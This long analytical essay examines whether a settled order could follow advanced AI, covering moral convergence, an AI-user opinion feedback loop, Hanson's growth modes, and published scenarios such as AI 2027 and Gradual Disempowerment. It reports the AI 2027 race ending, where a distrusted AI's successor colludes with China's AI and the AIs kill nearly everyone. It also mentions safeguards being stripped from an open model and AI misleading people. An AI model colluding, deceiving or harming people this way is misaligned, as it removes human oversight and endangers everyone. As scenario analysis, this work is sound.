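Powerful groups would have little reason to fix the future against one another if they all eventually wanted the same things. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of their draft readers expected even a global dictator to work out what makes the future valuable and pursue it. They examine whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would reach an accurate view of what is good and want to act on it. Those people would have to want what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone doesn't have this motivation if they help the poor but would carry on unchanged after learning that another cause mattered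 more.

There are some reasons for optimism. Many moral disagreements are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and superintelligent advisers could help settle what the consequences would be. A person might also run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each covering millions of years.

Wealth could help too, because even a weak concern for others could determine what very rich people do with most of their money. Suppose someone's benefit from spending on themselves is the natural logarithm of the number of dollars spent, while each dollar they give to others brings them a fixed benefit of one-millionth. After they have spent c dollars on themselves, spending another brings a benefit of about 1/c, which falls below one-millionth once c passes a million. Someone with a billion dollars would therefore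 spend a million on themselves and give away the other 99.9%.

But other desires may keep growing with wealth. Someone might want galaxies as collector's items, or a larger monument than a rival's. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Those billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of that income. This gives little support to the idea that wealth reliably makes people generous, though it doesn't directly test what people would do if they were a million times richer.

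Present agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. A person who thinks only pleasure matters and one who thinks people should get what they want can both support curing diseases. They will start to disagree when technology can produce endless bliss for beings with hardly any desires. Groups sometimes agree because of outside pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

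MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking away from a shared starting point. Two people who each walk 10 metres in a random direction end up about 13 metres apart on average, but if they each walk 100 miles, the average is about 127 miles. They would probably end up together only if both were heading for the same place, so the argument depends on whether moral reflection has such a destination.

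MacAskill and Moorhouse think objective moral truths, if they exist, would probably seem strange to most people. Some people might learn them without wanting to act on them, and others might avoid learning them. If there are no such truths, people have no common answer to converge on. Even two people who agree that only happiness matters could disagree about which experiences are happiest and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

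The worry that people would reject strange truths seems less convincing over very long periods. Advisers could have centuries to explain the arguments, and people could create new minds that already accept them. The worry that reflection may not lead everyone to the same views is harder to answer, because more time would then give people more opportunities to diverge. They still might not diverge, since they might influence one another as they think.

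MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would create a future close to the best possible, which they think requires agreement on many details. A settled order needs much less agreement, because groups with different values could divide resources and leave one another alone. In one of their examples, a group with ordinary moral views gets the Milky Way and a group that wants as much happiness as possible gets all the other reachable galaxies, so each gets nearly everything it wants.

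Groups with similar values may find it harder to strike a bargain. Worshippers of two rival gods may want the same resources for worship, while an environmentalist wants something else and could trade with either. Bargaining also allows threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless a person who does care hands over resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value.

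The timing of a bargain would affect how settled the result was. If groups could sign unbreakable contracts before they had finished thinking, their division of the galaxies could outlast the values that led them to agree to it. If the contracts could be changed, each new moral view could lead to another round of bargaining.

### Lock-in that nobody chose

People might also fix part of the future without intending to, such as by gradually handing decisions over to AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the possibility of ideas so persuasive that almost anyone who considers them adopts them and then can't give them up. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a more ordinary process, in which language models learn opinions from their users and repeat them back.

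In their mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements and share their estimates with an AI adviser, which combines them with its own estimate and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimate, so they count some evidence twice. The adviser then learns from their revised estimates.

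Let λ₁ be how much the adviser trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the adviser. A value of 1 means they give the other's opinion as much weight as their own, and 0 means they ignore it. With 100 people, each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by 100 × λ₁ × λ₂. If this factor is 0.9, the repeated evidence fades and new measurements bring everyone to the truth. If it is 1.1, evidence that has gone round the loop 50 times has about 117 times its original weight. New measurements can't outweigh it, so everyone becomes increasingly certain of an estimate based mostly on the earliest ones. This happens even if both levels of trust are only slightly above 0.1.

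The result is less alarming than it sounds, because this model counts an estimate as "false" unless it is exactly right. If 100 people make independent mistakes, their mistakes mostly cancel out, and the permanent error may be much smaller than one person's typical mistake. The loop would do more harm if people shared a prejudice from the start. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people may put less trust in an opinion drawn from a larger crowd, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge counteract the loop.

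They then ran a simulation in which the language model GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The simulated people began with opinions on four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum. One topic was whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinions and broadcast a combined view, and the people revised their own. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. In a run about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average moved from near the middle of a 0-to-1 scale to about 0.9.

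This is weak evidence about real people. GPT-4.1-Nano played every part, the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and nobody received new evidence. The agreement may partly reflect how the model tends to revise one paragraph after reading another.

Qiu and colleagues also analysed about 838,000 real chats between 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in the users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the loop was operating, they expected variety to fall over time, and to fall faster whenever a version trained on more recent human data replaced an old one.

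On their main measure, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend did turn downward at all three version changes they could test. They also followed the most active 1% of users individually and found that version changes were associated with less variety on all six measures. Only two of those results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure wasn't one of them.

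Other changes around the same dates could explain the fall in variety, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain what caused it. They also had to assume that these users resembled the people whose data trained the new versions. Variety of concepts differs from variety of opinion, since a thousand people who all ask about abortion may disagree about it completely. A year of data also can't show that a change is permanent.

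A loop like this would have no ruler to defend it, so it might be easier to break than a dictatorship. AI companies could, for example, give less weight to opinions that their own systems had influenced. But people would first have to notice the loop, even as it made them more confident in the beliefs it reinforced. The same difficulty could affect moral reflection. If rival powers consulted similar AI advisers that had learned from those powers' existing beliefs, they might agree without being able to tell whether good arguments or the loop had produced the agreement.

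## How many more technological transitions could follow the first?

New technology can end a social order even when its rulers want to keep it. Farming and industry both transformed existing societies, and AI may do the same. The best-known attempt to project this series forward is Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998).

### Hunting, farming and industry

Hanson divides the history of the world economy into a few long periods, or modes, each with its own steady growth rate. His data are 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, going back to two million BC. Nobody measured world product until recently, so most of these figures are estimated from population. The economic historian Brad DeLong reasoned that most people in the past lived near subsistence, so output could be estimated from the size and growth rate of the population.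 Hanson used DeLong's series but replaced the oldest figures with genetic estimates, which suggest there were about 10,000 people two million years ago.

Hanson then fitted curves to the series. If an old economy produces x and a new one produces y, their combined output in his preferred model is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, the two add up. When a is large, the total is close to the larger of the two, so growth speeds up abruptly once the new economy overtakes the old. When a is close to zero, the change is very gradual. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. To explain the difference, Hanson suggests that farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other.

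| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times |

Hanson includes brains because their growth seems to be what mattered before there was a human economy. The figure for industry looks too fast, since the world economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. He attributes the difference to industry still taking over from farming.

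If the next growth mode brings a similar speed-up, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson is less sure when this might happen. Hunting and farming each multiplied world product by a few hundred before a faster mode replaced them. If industry had followed that pattern, its replacement would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, before he finished the paper. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120. In the December 2000 version, he writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. He mentions computers that replace most human labour as a possible cause.

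To test his method, he fitted the curves again using only data up to 1900. A simpler model, which adds four curves together, predicted that world product would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The model he prefers predicted only 22-fold growth. Since 2000, that model has predicted too much growth. The figures in the table imply that world product should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). Part of the gap may come from differences in how the two data series measure output. Even so, the world economy shows no sign of approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years.

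### Weak data and very few transitions

DeLong's population figures for most of the farming era trace back to the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) shows that for most countries the atlas's figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones gave about a third of countries the same growth between AD 1 and 1000. They also defended their world total for AD 1 partly on the grounds that it fitted an exponential curve. Fitting exponential curves to these figures may therefore just recover what McEvedy and Jones assumed.

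The number of past transitions is also uncertain. In *The False Calm Before Steam*, DeLong treats his long-run growth rates as guesses, and he divides the past more finely than Hanson does. He estimates that technology improved by 0.056% a year from 800 to 1500, 0.17% from 1500 to 1770, 0.33% from 1770 to 1870, and at least 2.1% since then. These rates imply three accelerations since 1500, the largest only about sixfold.

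Even with perfect data, Hanson's series would contain just two economic transitions. Suppose we measure each speed-up in doublings and treat the speed-ups as random draws from one normal distribution. A 95% prediction interval based on two transitions then runs from no speed-up to a speed-up of about 40,000 times. If we add the step from brain growth to hunting, the interval shrinks to between 50 and 650 times. So most of the apparent precision comes from counting the evolution of animal brains as part of economic history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern, though he thinks Hanson's projection is a reasonable best guess.

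The modern acceleration in growth may have been a single event. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found almost no evidence in several archaeological and historical datasets that growth had been steadily accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. A one-off change fitted the evidence at least as well. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a series of three exponentials has many more parameters than one smoothly accelerating curve, yet still fits the data since 1500 very badly.

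In Roodman's model, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy raised to the power of 0.55, so a tenfold increase in world product makes growth about 3.5 times as fast. The model has no separate transitions to count. It also predicts infinite output, in a median year of 2047. Roodman knows this is physically impossible, but he takes it as a sign that the economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. He also accepts that growth may have accelerated in bursts, because output in 1820 was surprisingly high compared with what his model predicted from data up to 1700.

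These disputes leave a modest conclusion, close to the one in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. The pace of growth has changed a great deal before, and 120 years of steady growth isn't enough to rule out another change. But we can learn very little from this history about how many changes are still to come.

### Why stop at one more?

Hanson applies his pattern only once, but Roodman points out in a reply to Garfinkel that Hanson could have kept applying it, and that another revolution might then follow within days. Suppose each growth mode lasts for nine doublings and is 150 times as fast as the one before. A mode that doubles every two weeks would last 18 weeks. The next would double every 2.2 hours and last 20 hours, and the one after that would double every 54 seconds. Infinitely many modes would begin and end within 21 hours of the end of the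 two-week mode.

No real economy could do this, so something has to end the series. Hanson thinks an infinite series is unreasonable. He calculates that even a slow next mode, in which the economy doubled every two years for 20 doublings, would last only 40 years, and he expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades.

Energy gives a rough idea of how many modes could fit before then. People use about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much. If energy use rose in line with output and each mode multiplied output by 300, there would be room for five more modes, but a sixth would need more power than the Sun produces. Using energy more efficiently could make room for others. Other stars would be little help to an economy that doubled every few weeks, because even light takes four years to reach the nearest one. So physical limits rule out an endless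 series of growth modes, but not several more.

### When the inventions run out

An invention can also upset a political order without changing the growth rate much, as the printing press did. The usual reason to expect such upheavals to end is that civilization will eventually reach technological maturity, which assumes that the number of important inventions is limited.

Suppose there are 100 inventions that could overturn an order, and each has a 1% chance of being discovered in any decade. On average, society would find half of them within about 700 years and the last after about 5,000. But some inventions are probably far harder to find than others. If ten typically took a century to find, ten took a thousand years, ten took ten thousand, and so on, there would be roughly as many upheavals between the years 1,000 and 10,000 as between 10,000 and 100,000. The quiet periods would keep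 getting longer, which would look a lot like repeated lock-in, and people living in one could easily mistake it for technological maturity.

According to current physics, a limited amount of matter and energy in a limited space can take only finitely many distinguishable forms, so the number of inventions that could be made from it is also finite. That number can still be far too large to search. For example, there are about 10^130 possible proteins made of 100 amino acids. If every atom in the observable universe could test a million billion of them each second, the search would take about 10^35 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

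But most of those proteins would be useless or nearly identical, and large improvements should run out much sooner than new designs. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned about 1% of its fuel's energy into work. The best gas-fired power stations now manage over 60%, and no engine can exceed 100%, so the efficiency that remains to be gained is less than twofold. However, we know such limits only for things we already measure. Nobody in 1712 could have included computing speed in a list of things to improve, and Popper's argument about the growth of knowledge suggests that nobody could ever prove such a list complete.

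Roodman also discusses evidence that advances take more research than they used to. This need not slow progress while a growing economy can pay for more research, much of which AI could do. The increasing need for research would matter more once limits on energy and matter stopped economic growth.

The weaker premise in the argument from maturity is that only new technology overturns orders. In the seventh century, Arab armies destroyed the Persian Empire and took Syria and Egypt from Byzantium within about 20 years. They had a new religion but no important new weapon. Philosophical and political ideas could therefore keep causing upheavals even after there was no new technology left to invent.

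A civilisation of very capable minds might eventually work through all the important ideas as well, but old ideas can still be disruptive. The French revolutionaries of the 1790s borrowed heavily from the Roman Republic, which had ended more than 1,800 years earlier. As long as societies can forget old ideas or grow tired of current ones, they can go back to something they tried before. Technological maturity would then rule out open-ended technical change, but societies could still cycle through the same ideas.

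An end to economic growth need not bring political calm either. On Hanson's figures, the farming economy took about 900 years to double, long enough for four ancient empires of the average length in Arbesman's list, 220 years, to rise and fall in turn. The end of growth might even make conflict worse, because each group could then get richer only at the expense of another. But slow growth can also accompany stability, as in Japan, where the Tokugawa shoguns kept power for over 250 years while the economy grew slowly by modern standards. Technological maturity would probably do most to stabilize an order that had already dealt with rivals, rebellions and succession, since new inventions might be its main remaining threat.

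### Five centuries in five years

AI could also change how much history fits into a given number of years. In a 2026 essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines trillions of AI systems that think and act a hundred times as fast as people. He compares living beside them to being an ordinary person in England from 1520 to 2020 who experiences time a hundred times more slowly than everyone else, so that the five centuries feel like five years.

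In the first of those years, England breaks with Rome in February, burns Protestants in May and is Protestant again by the end of the month. Daily life hardly changes. In the fourth year, railways spread within two months, the telephone arrives in July, and the First World War begins in December. At this speed, a life of 80 years would cover 8,000 years of events. By Hanson's dates, farming came to dominate the world economy less than 8,000 years ago, so one person could live through changes as large as the shifts to both farming and industry.

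However, faster thinking doesn't necessarily make history move faster. Wars and revolutions depend on how often people or AIs make important decisions, and a society could think a hundred times as fast without making those decisions any more often. Factories also take time to build, and some experiments can't be hurried. If 10% of the time a change takes can't be shortened, and the rest goes a hundred times faster, the whole change happens only about nine times as fast. Five centuries of history would then take about 55 years, or about ten years if only 1% can't be shortened.

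Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, an 80-year life would cover 800 years of change at the usual rate. That is long enough for several empires to rise and fall, but far shorter than the 6,000 years or more between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

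Greater speed would also end the series sooner. If society needed 5,000 years to find its 100 disruptive inventions, a hundredfold speed-up would cut the time to 50 years. Someone who was young at the start could live through all the upheavals and then see whether a settled order followed.

### Several AI transitions instead of one

Forecasts about what follows "the transition" to advanced AI assume that there will be just one. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that AI will probably transform different parts of society at different times, and it describes three possible sequences:

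- AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it rapidly improve itself. Superintelligence then arrives in a world much like today's.
- AI first speeds up the economy and research in general. Some people become extremely rich and many others lose their jobs, and AI begins to improve itself rapidly only later.
- AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. More independent systems arrive afterwards and become part of this network.

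These sequences are illustrations, and Forethought is more confident that the sequence matters than about which one is likely. It doubts that the first sequence will happen, because technology rarely advances in large jumps, so AI systems that fall short of AGI should be capable enough to change a great deal.

The sequence affects which lasting order society could settle into. In the first case, today's governments and companies would face superintelligence. In the second, different groups might hold power by then. In the third, people might be much better at making agreements, or AI might have misled many of them about what they were agreeing to. An early transformation could also lock in some features of society before later transformations arrived. For example, if most people already relied on a few AI systems to tell them what was true, whoever controlled those systems could strongly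 influence any constitution written after AGI.

Even if historians later counted all of this as one transition, the order that followed the first step would be no more secure. A coalition that gained world dominance through its economy could lose it three years later if a rival automated research first.

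## What do published AI scenarios assume about the very long run?

A published scenario about that coalition might end after two years, with the coalition still dominating the world. Readers could easily take this ending for the long-run outcome, although nothing in the story would show that the coalition's dominance lasts.

Scenario analysis helps planners prepare for several futures without deciding which one will happen. They choose the uncertainties that matter most, write a plausible story for each of a few combinations, and check how their plans would do in each. The oil company Shell made the method famous in the early 1970s, when its planners described sudden oil shortages shortly before the crisis of 1973. Convergence Analysis, a research group, studies which AI scenarios are likely and which strategies work well across them.

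A scenario describes how events could unfold, while a forecast gives a probability for a defined event. Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to come true as written. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance.

Detail also makes a story more convincing. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its scenario couldn't happen without the break in relations that the first group was asked about.

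A scenario's end date also matters. Suppose a world government forms in 2030 and the scenario ends in 2032. If such governments last 300 years on average, roughly as long as the empires Ciliberti studied, this one has less than a 1% chance of falling in those two years. If they last a million years on average, the chance is even smaller. In both cases the government would almost certainly still be in power in 2032, so its survival until then is hardly any evidence that it is permanent.

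Definitions can create the same impression. Convergence Analysis, like Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, builds irreversibility into its definition of transformative AI. But further change can follow an irreversible one. By 1700, nobody could have returned the world to hunting and gathering, yet industry later transformed farming societies.

### From four years to a trillion

Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* sorts scenarios for humanity's long-term future into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In a plateau, civilisation levels off, and in posthumanity, technology radically changes what people are. These families mostly describe how advanced a civilisation becomes, so they leave open who rules it. A civilisation on a plateau could go through thousands of revolutions, and a posthuman one might have a single government or be permanently at war.

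Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, ask what civilisation will look like in a million, a billion or a trillion years. They include any civilisation that descends from today's, even if robots run it. They compare researchers who study only the next few decades to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight, where it is easiest to see. Their four classes of trajectory are:

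- the status quo, in which civilisation stays broadly recognisable;
- catastrophe;
- technological transformation;
- expansion into space.

Published AI scenarios assume that the status quo probably won't last, because technology and society are changing quickly and the brightening Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

In Baum and colleagues' account of catastrophe, something close to lock-in could happen repeatedly. The Earth's climate has been warm for about 15,000 of every 100,000 years, and people developed farming in only one of the last three warm periods. Suppose survivors forgot how to farm and had to wait for another suitable period. If one warm period in three is suitable, they would wait about 300,000 years on average. For most of that time, living in hunting bands would look permanent, but farming would eventually replace it. Baum and colleagues warn that three warm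 periods are too few for a reliable estimate, and they think survivors might well keep farming or quickly recover it. They are less confident that industry would return, since it began only once, in Britain, and the most accessible fossil fuels are now gone.

They also sketch futures in which growth continues for ever, reaches a size limit, stops at some date or ends in a crash, and they mention that civilisation could rise and fall repeatedly. Their graphs, however, show only an overall measure of civilisation's size, so the line could look the same whether one government lasted a million years or thousands followed one another. Their scheme therefore allows for later transitions but can't be used to distinguish a lasting order from one that keeps changing.

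Scenarios about AI usually cover much less time. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company and has two endings. In the first, the company keeps racing against China, using an AI system it has reason to distrust. That system's successor makes a deal with China's AI, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons and begin spreading into space. In the second, the company slows down and builds AI that its staff can monitor. The United States and China agree to a treaty that AI enforces, the Chinese government falls, and by 2030 a world government under American leadership is starting to settle the solar system.

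Neither ending explores what might come after it. Extinction would be final for humans, but the AIs could still split into rival groups once they were many light years apart. The world government in the other ending has loyal AI and no rivals, two of the conditions that *AGI and Lock-in* considers most important for a lasting order. But it has hardly begun to govern, and the story leaves open how control will pass from the small group that holds it to anyone else.

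*Advanced AI* (2025), by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios that differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how few organisations develop it. The team used morphological analysis, in which researchers list the uncertain factors and the forms each could take, then look for combinations that make sense. Five factors with three forms each would give 243 combinations, so five scenarios leave out nearly all of them.

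Özcan and colleagues offer scenarios to help policymakers think through their choices, and don't claim that one of them will happen. In the first, "The Plateau", AI progress slows in 2026, though in reality AI kept improving quickly that year. The scenario then splits in two. In "A Bright Winter", a huge training run disappoints investors, and by 2029 most people regard AI as an ordinary tool. In "Decentralised Mayhem", a similar run succeeds, and criminals get hold of powerful AI that anyone can download. A second scenario, "Big AI", ends either with AI agents driving growth while workers lose out, or with a few companies so powerful that even governments can't challenge them.

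*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives no timetable. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence through many small steps, even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

| Scenarios | Period covered | Final situation | What holds it in place | Later transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Future of Humanity* | The whole future | Extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau or posthumanity | Differs by family | Yes, except after extinction |
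| Baum and colleagues | As long as civilisation could exist | Status quo, catastrophe, transformation or expansion into space | Sometimes a limit on size | Yes, including repeated rise and fall |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 2025 to about 2030 | AIs replace humanity | No humans or rival AIs remain | Not explored |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | 2025 to about 2030 | A world government led by the United States | Loyal AI and an enforced treaty | Not explored |
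| Kulveit and colleagues | No dates | People have little or no influence, and may die out | Economies and states no longer need people | Not for humans; open for AIs |
| Özcan and colleagues, "The Plateau" | 2025 to 2029 | AI as an everyday tool, or constant defence against cyberattacks | Slow progress, or new laws and security systems | Possible, but the story stops |

The scenario sets that cover the most time are the vaguest about the political outcome, and the most detailed endings come after only a few years. Karnofsky's three categories sort futures by whether an order lasts, but none of the scenario sets does.

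### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they can't work without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore need people to make their products and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Cultures need people to pass on ideas, so even harmful ideas have lasted only when enough people survived to spread them.

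People also influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. AI could weaken both kinds of influence in the following way:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most work. Companies that keep human workers lose business to those that don't.
2. People earn less and so buy less, which gives companies less reason to make what they want.
3. Governments get more of their revenue from AI companies and need fewer officials and soldiers, so they have less reason to listen to citizens. Some oil-rich states, which depend little on taxing their people, already show this pattern.
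4. AI produces and spreads more of the news, art and arguments that shape opinion. Ideas can then succeed without benefiting any human community.
5. Companies that gain from these changes use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the next change easier.

Attempts to stop this process in one area can make another area more vulnerable. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, so that people could still buy things. But citizens would depend on the government for money, and it would no longer need their taxes. Similarly, a state that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain more power over what they could read.

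In a mild outcome, people might be richer than today but control an ever smaller share of a growing economy. At worst, AI businesses could outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford to live.

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of human influence "effectively irreversible". Past governments could ruin or kill large numbers of their subjects, but they still needed people, and a system that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. A state run by AI would not depend on people in this way, so strikes, mutinies or revolts would pose little threat to it, as with the dominant institution in *AGI and Lock-in*.

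This explains why people might be unable to recover their influence by themselves, but it is a weaker argument that nobody else could restore it. One AI-run state might defeat another and give the defeated state's human inhabitants a vote, perhaps because the winner's AI systems still followed instructions that humans had written long before. Such a rescue may be unlikely, but it would have many chances to happen over a million years.

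The claim of permanence also covers only whether humans have influence. Companies that replaced people because of competition would presumably keep competing afterwards. AI-run states could conquer one another, and new kinds of AI could replace old ones, for as long as civilisation lasted. Gradual disempowerment could therefore lock in humans' loss of influence without producing a settled order.

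### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss leads to further losses. In real societies, losses also provoke resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, American film and television writers went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI. The professionals who stand to lose work to AI may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

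Jedlička imagines two opposing blocs forming. People who earned their living from the AI industry would defend it, while people who had lost jobs or freedom to it would want to restrict it. The conflict might go differently in the United States, China and the European Union, because their laws and institutions differ. He therefore rejects the idea of one steady, worldwide decline.

He adds that people may react before the technology arrives. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. A prediction about AI can instead make itself false, if fear of superintelligence causes such an upheaval that nobody builds it. He calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity", as distinct from the technological one people expect.

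Part of this criticism is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and they propose countermeasures, including taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight. Jedlička grants that they mention revolution but objects that they assume AI security forces would contain it. He is right that they never follow a case in which resistance succeeds, but the machine-breakers he cites failed to stop the machines. He also concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently, and that decades of gradual disempowerment might pass before any revolt.

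*Gradual Disempowerment* appeared before his critique, but it supports a good reply, which is that resistance requires the influence people are losing. In a simple economic model in the paper, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse shortly before it can do every task. Workers would therefore have the most power to strike while their wages were rising, when they had little reason to. By the time wages collapsed, employers would hardly need workers.

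Competition between countries supports the same reply. A country that restricted AI to protect its people might become poorer and weaker than countries that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect that most limits on AI will only cause delay unless countries coordinate. So the different paths that Jedlička expects might not stay different for long, although a large and secure country could probably keep to its own path for some time.

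Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, points out that societies eventually built new institutions to deal with earlier upheavals, from the printing press to nuclear weapons. That favours Jedlička, but people ran all those institutions, so this history is of limited help in judging what happens when institutions no longer need people to run them.

A small model, with invented numbers, shows how both sides could be right. Let x be people's influence as a share of what they have today. Each year, AI displaces a fraction a of it, and resistance wins some back. Resistance grows with what people have lost, 1 − x, and also with x², because people need influence both to organise and to make those in power give way. If b is the strength of resistance, influence changes each year by

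−ax + bx²(1 − x).

Gains and losses balance when x(1 − x) = a/b. If a/b is 0.16, they balance at 80% and 20% of full influence. People who start with full influence drift down to 80% and stay there, because any further loss provokes enough resistance to reverse it. But if a war or coup pushed them below 20%, they would gradually lose the rest.

If AI then improves so that a/b rises to 0.24, the two balancing points move to 60% and 40%. Once a/b passes 0.25, there is no balancing point, and influence falls towards zero wherever it starts. After a slow decline from 80% to 60%, the next small improvement in AI could therefore send influence towards zero, which someone who had watched the slow decline might not expect.

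Reversing a collapse of human influence is harder than preventing it. If influence has already fallen to 30%, people have to bring a/b below 0.21 to recover. At 5%, they have to bring a/b below about 0.05, a fifth of the level that started the collapse. One way to understand "effectively irreversible" is that recovery stays possible in principle but requires a larger change as people become less able to make it. Whether Jedlička is right to expect effective resistance would then depend on how a and b compare in real societies, and nobody has measured either.

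### Continuing past the last scene

Jedlička wants scenarios with more branches but doesn't offer a full procedure for writing them. One simple method is to take a published ending and ask who could overturn it, how they could do it, and how likely they would be to succeed in any given year.

In "Decentralised Mayhem", a scenario ending by Özcan and colleagues, a group of researchers finds a way to remove the safeguards from a powerful AI model that anyone can download. This happens in December 2027. Criminals use versions of the model to attack shops, transport networks and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. Small businesses resent having to buy protection from a few AI companies. By the middle of 2029, they write, "a new digital equilibrium begins to settle".

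The story itself suggests several groups that could upset this equilibrium. The yearly chances below are guesses, included to show the method.

| Who | By what means | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Train a dangerous model that stays under the legal limit | 4% |
| Countries outside the ban | Publish a powerful model that anyone can download | 3% |
| Small businesses and other voters | Elect governments that take over the security companies | 2% |
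| The security companies | Threaten to withdraw protection unless governments obey them | 1% |

The first threat gets the highest number because the law limits how much computation developers may use, while training methods keep getting more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that needs ten times the legal limit today will need less than the limit in three and a half years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to compensate, and a low enough limit would start to cover ordinary software.

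The four chances add up to about 10% a year, so the equilibrium has roughly a one in eight chance of lasting 20 years. If every number is ten times too high, the equilibrium would last about a century on average, which is still very short on the scale of this question. For an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, the total risk would have to be about 0.007% a year, or one in 14,000.

The next step is to follow at least two branches. In the first, the security companies win. Every government depends on them for protection, which lets them find and weaken possible rivals. If their risk of losing power started at 2% a year and fell each year to 90% of the previous year's level, they would have about an 82% chance of never losing it. This branch probably ends with power settled, though the companies could keep changing the laws.

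If criminals succeed first, governments respond to the new wave of attacks by lowering the legal limit and starting to inspect data centres. The writer then asks the same questions about this new arrangement. The companies may still be able to take over. If the probability that they do so stays at 1% a year through one arrangement after another, they will take over after a century on average, and the second branch will lead to the same outcome as the first.

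But governments might learn from each crisis how to depend less on the companies. If the 1% annual chance of a company takeover fell by a tenth each year, the probability that the companies ever took over would be just under 10%. Criminals, foreign governments and voters could then keep overturning arrangements indefinitely.

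## What changes in practice if no order is final?

If people keep overturning one arrangement after another, the laws they pass this century may make no difference to anyone alive in a million years. MacAskill writes in his Forethought essay on path dependence that one of the most common objections to trying to improve the very long-run future is that the effects of what people do now will eventually "wash out". People who make this objection often treat extinction as the exception, because it is permanent. They conclude that anyone who cares about the distant future should work on human survival and worry much less about what kind of society survives.

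### Does everything except extinction wash out?

Many people who focus on survival also want to stop AI from taking over, but the objection undermines that work. AI systems that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of their own. This would be worse in the long run only if whoever wins power now will still affect how good things are in the very distant future, which the objection denies. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a consistent sceptic would only try to keep some civilisation descended from ours going, and would have no long-run reason to work on AI alignment.

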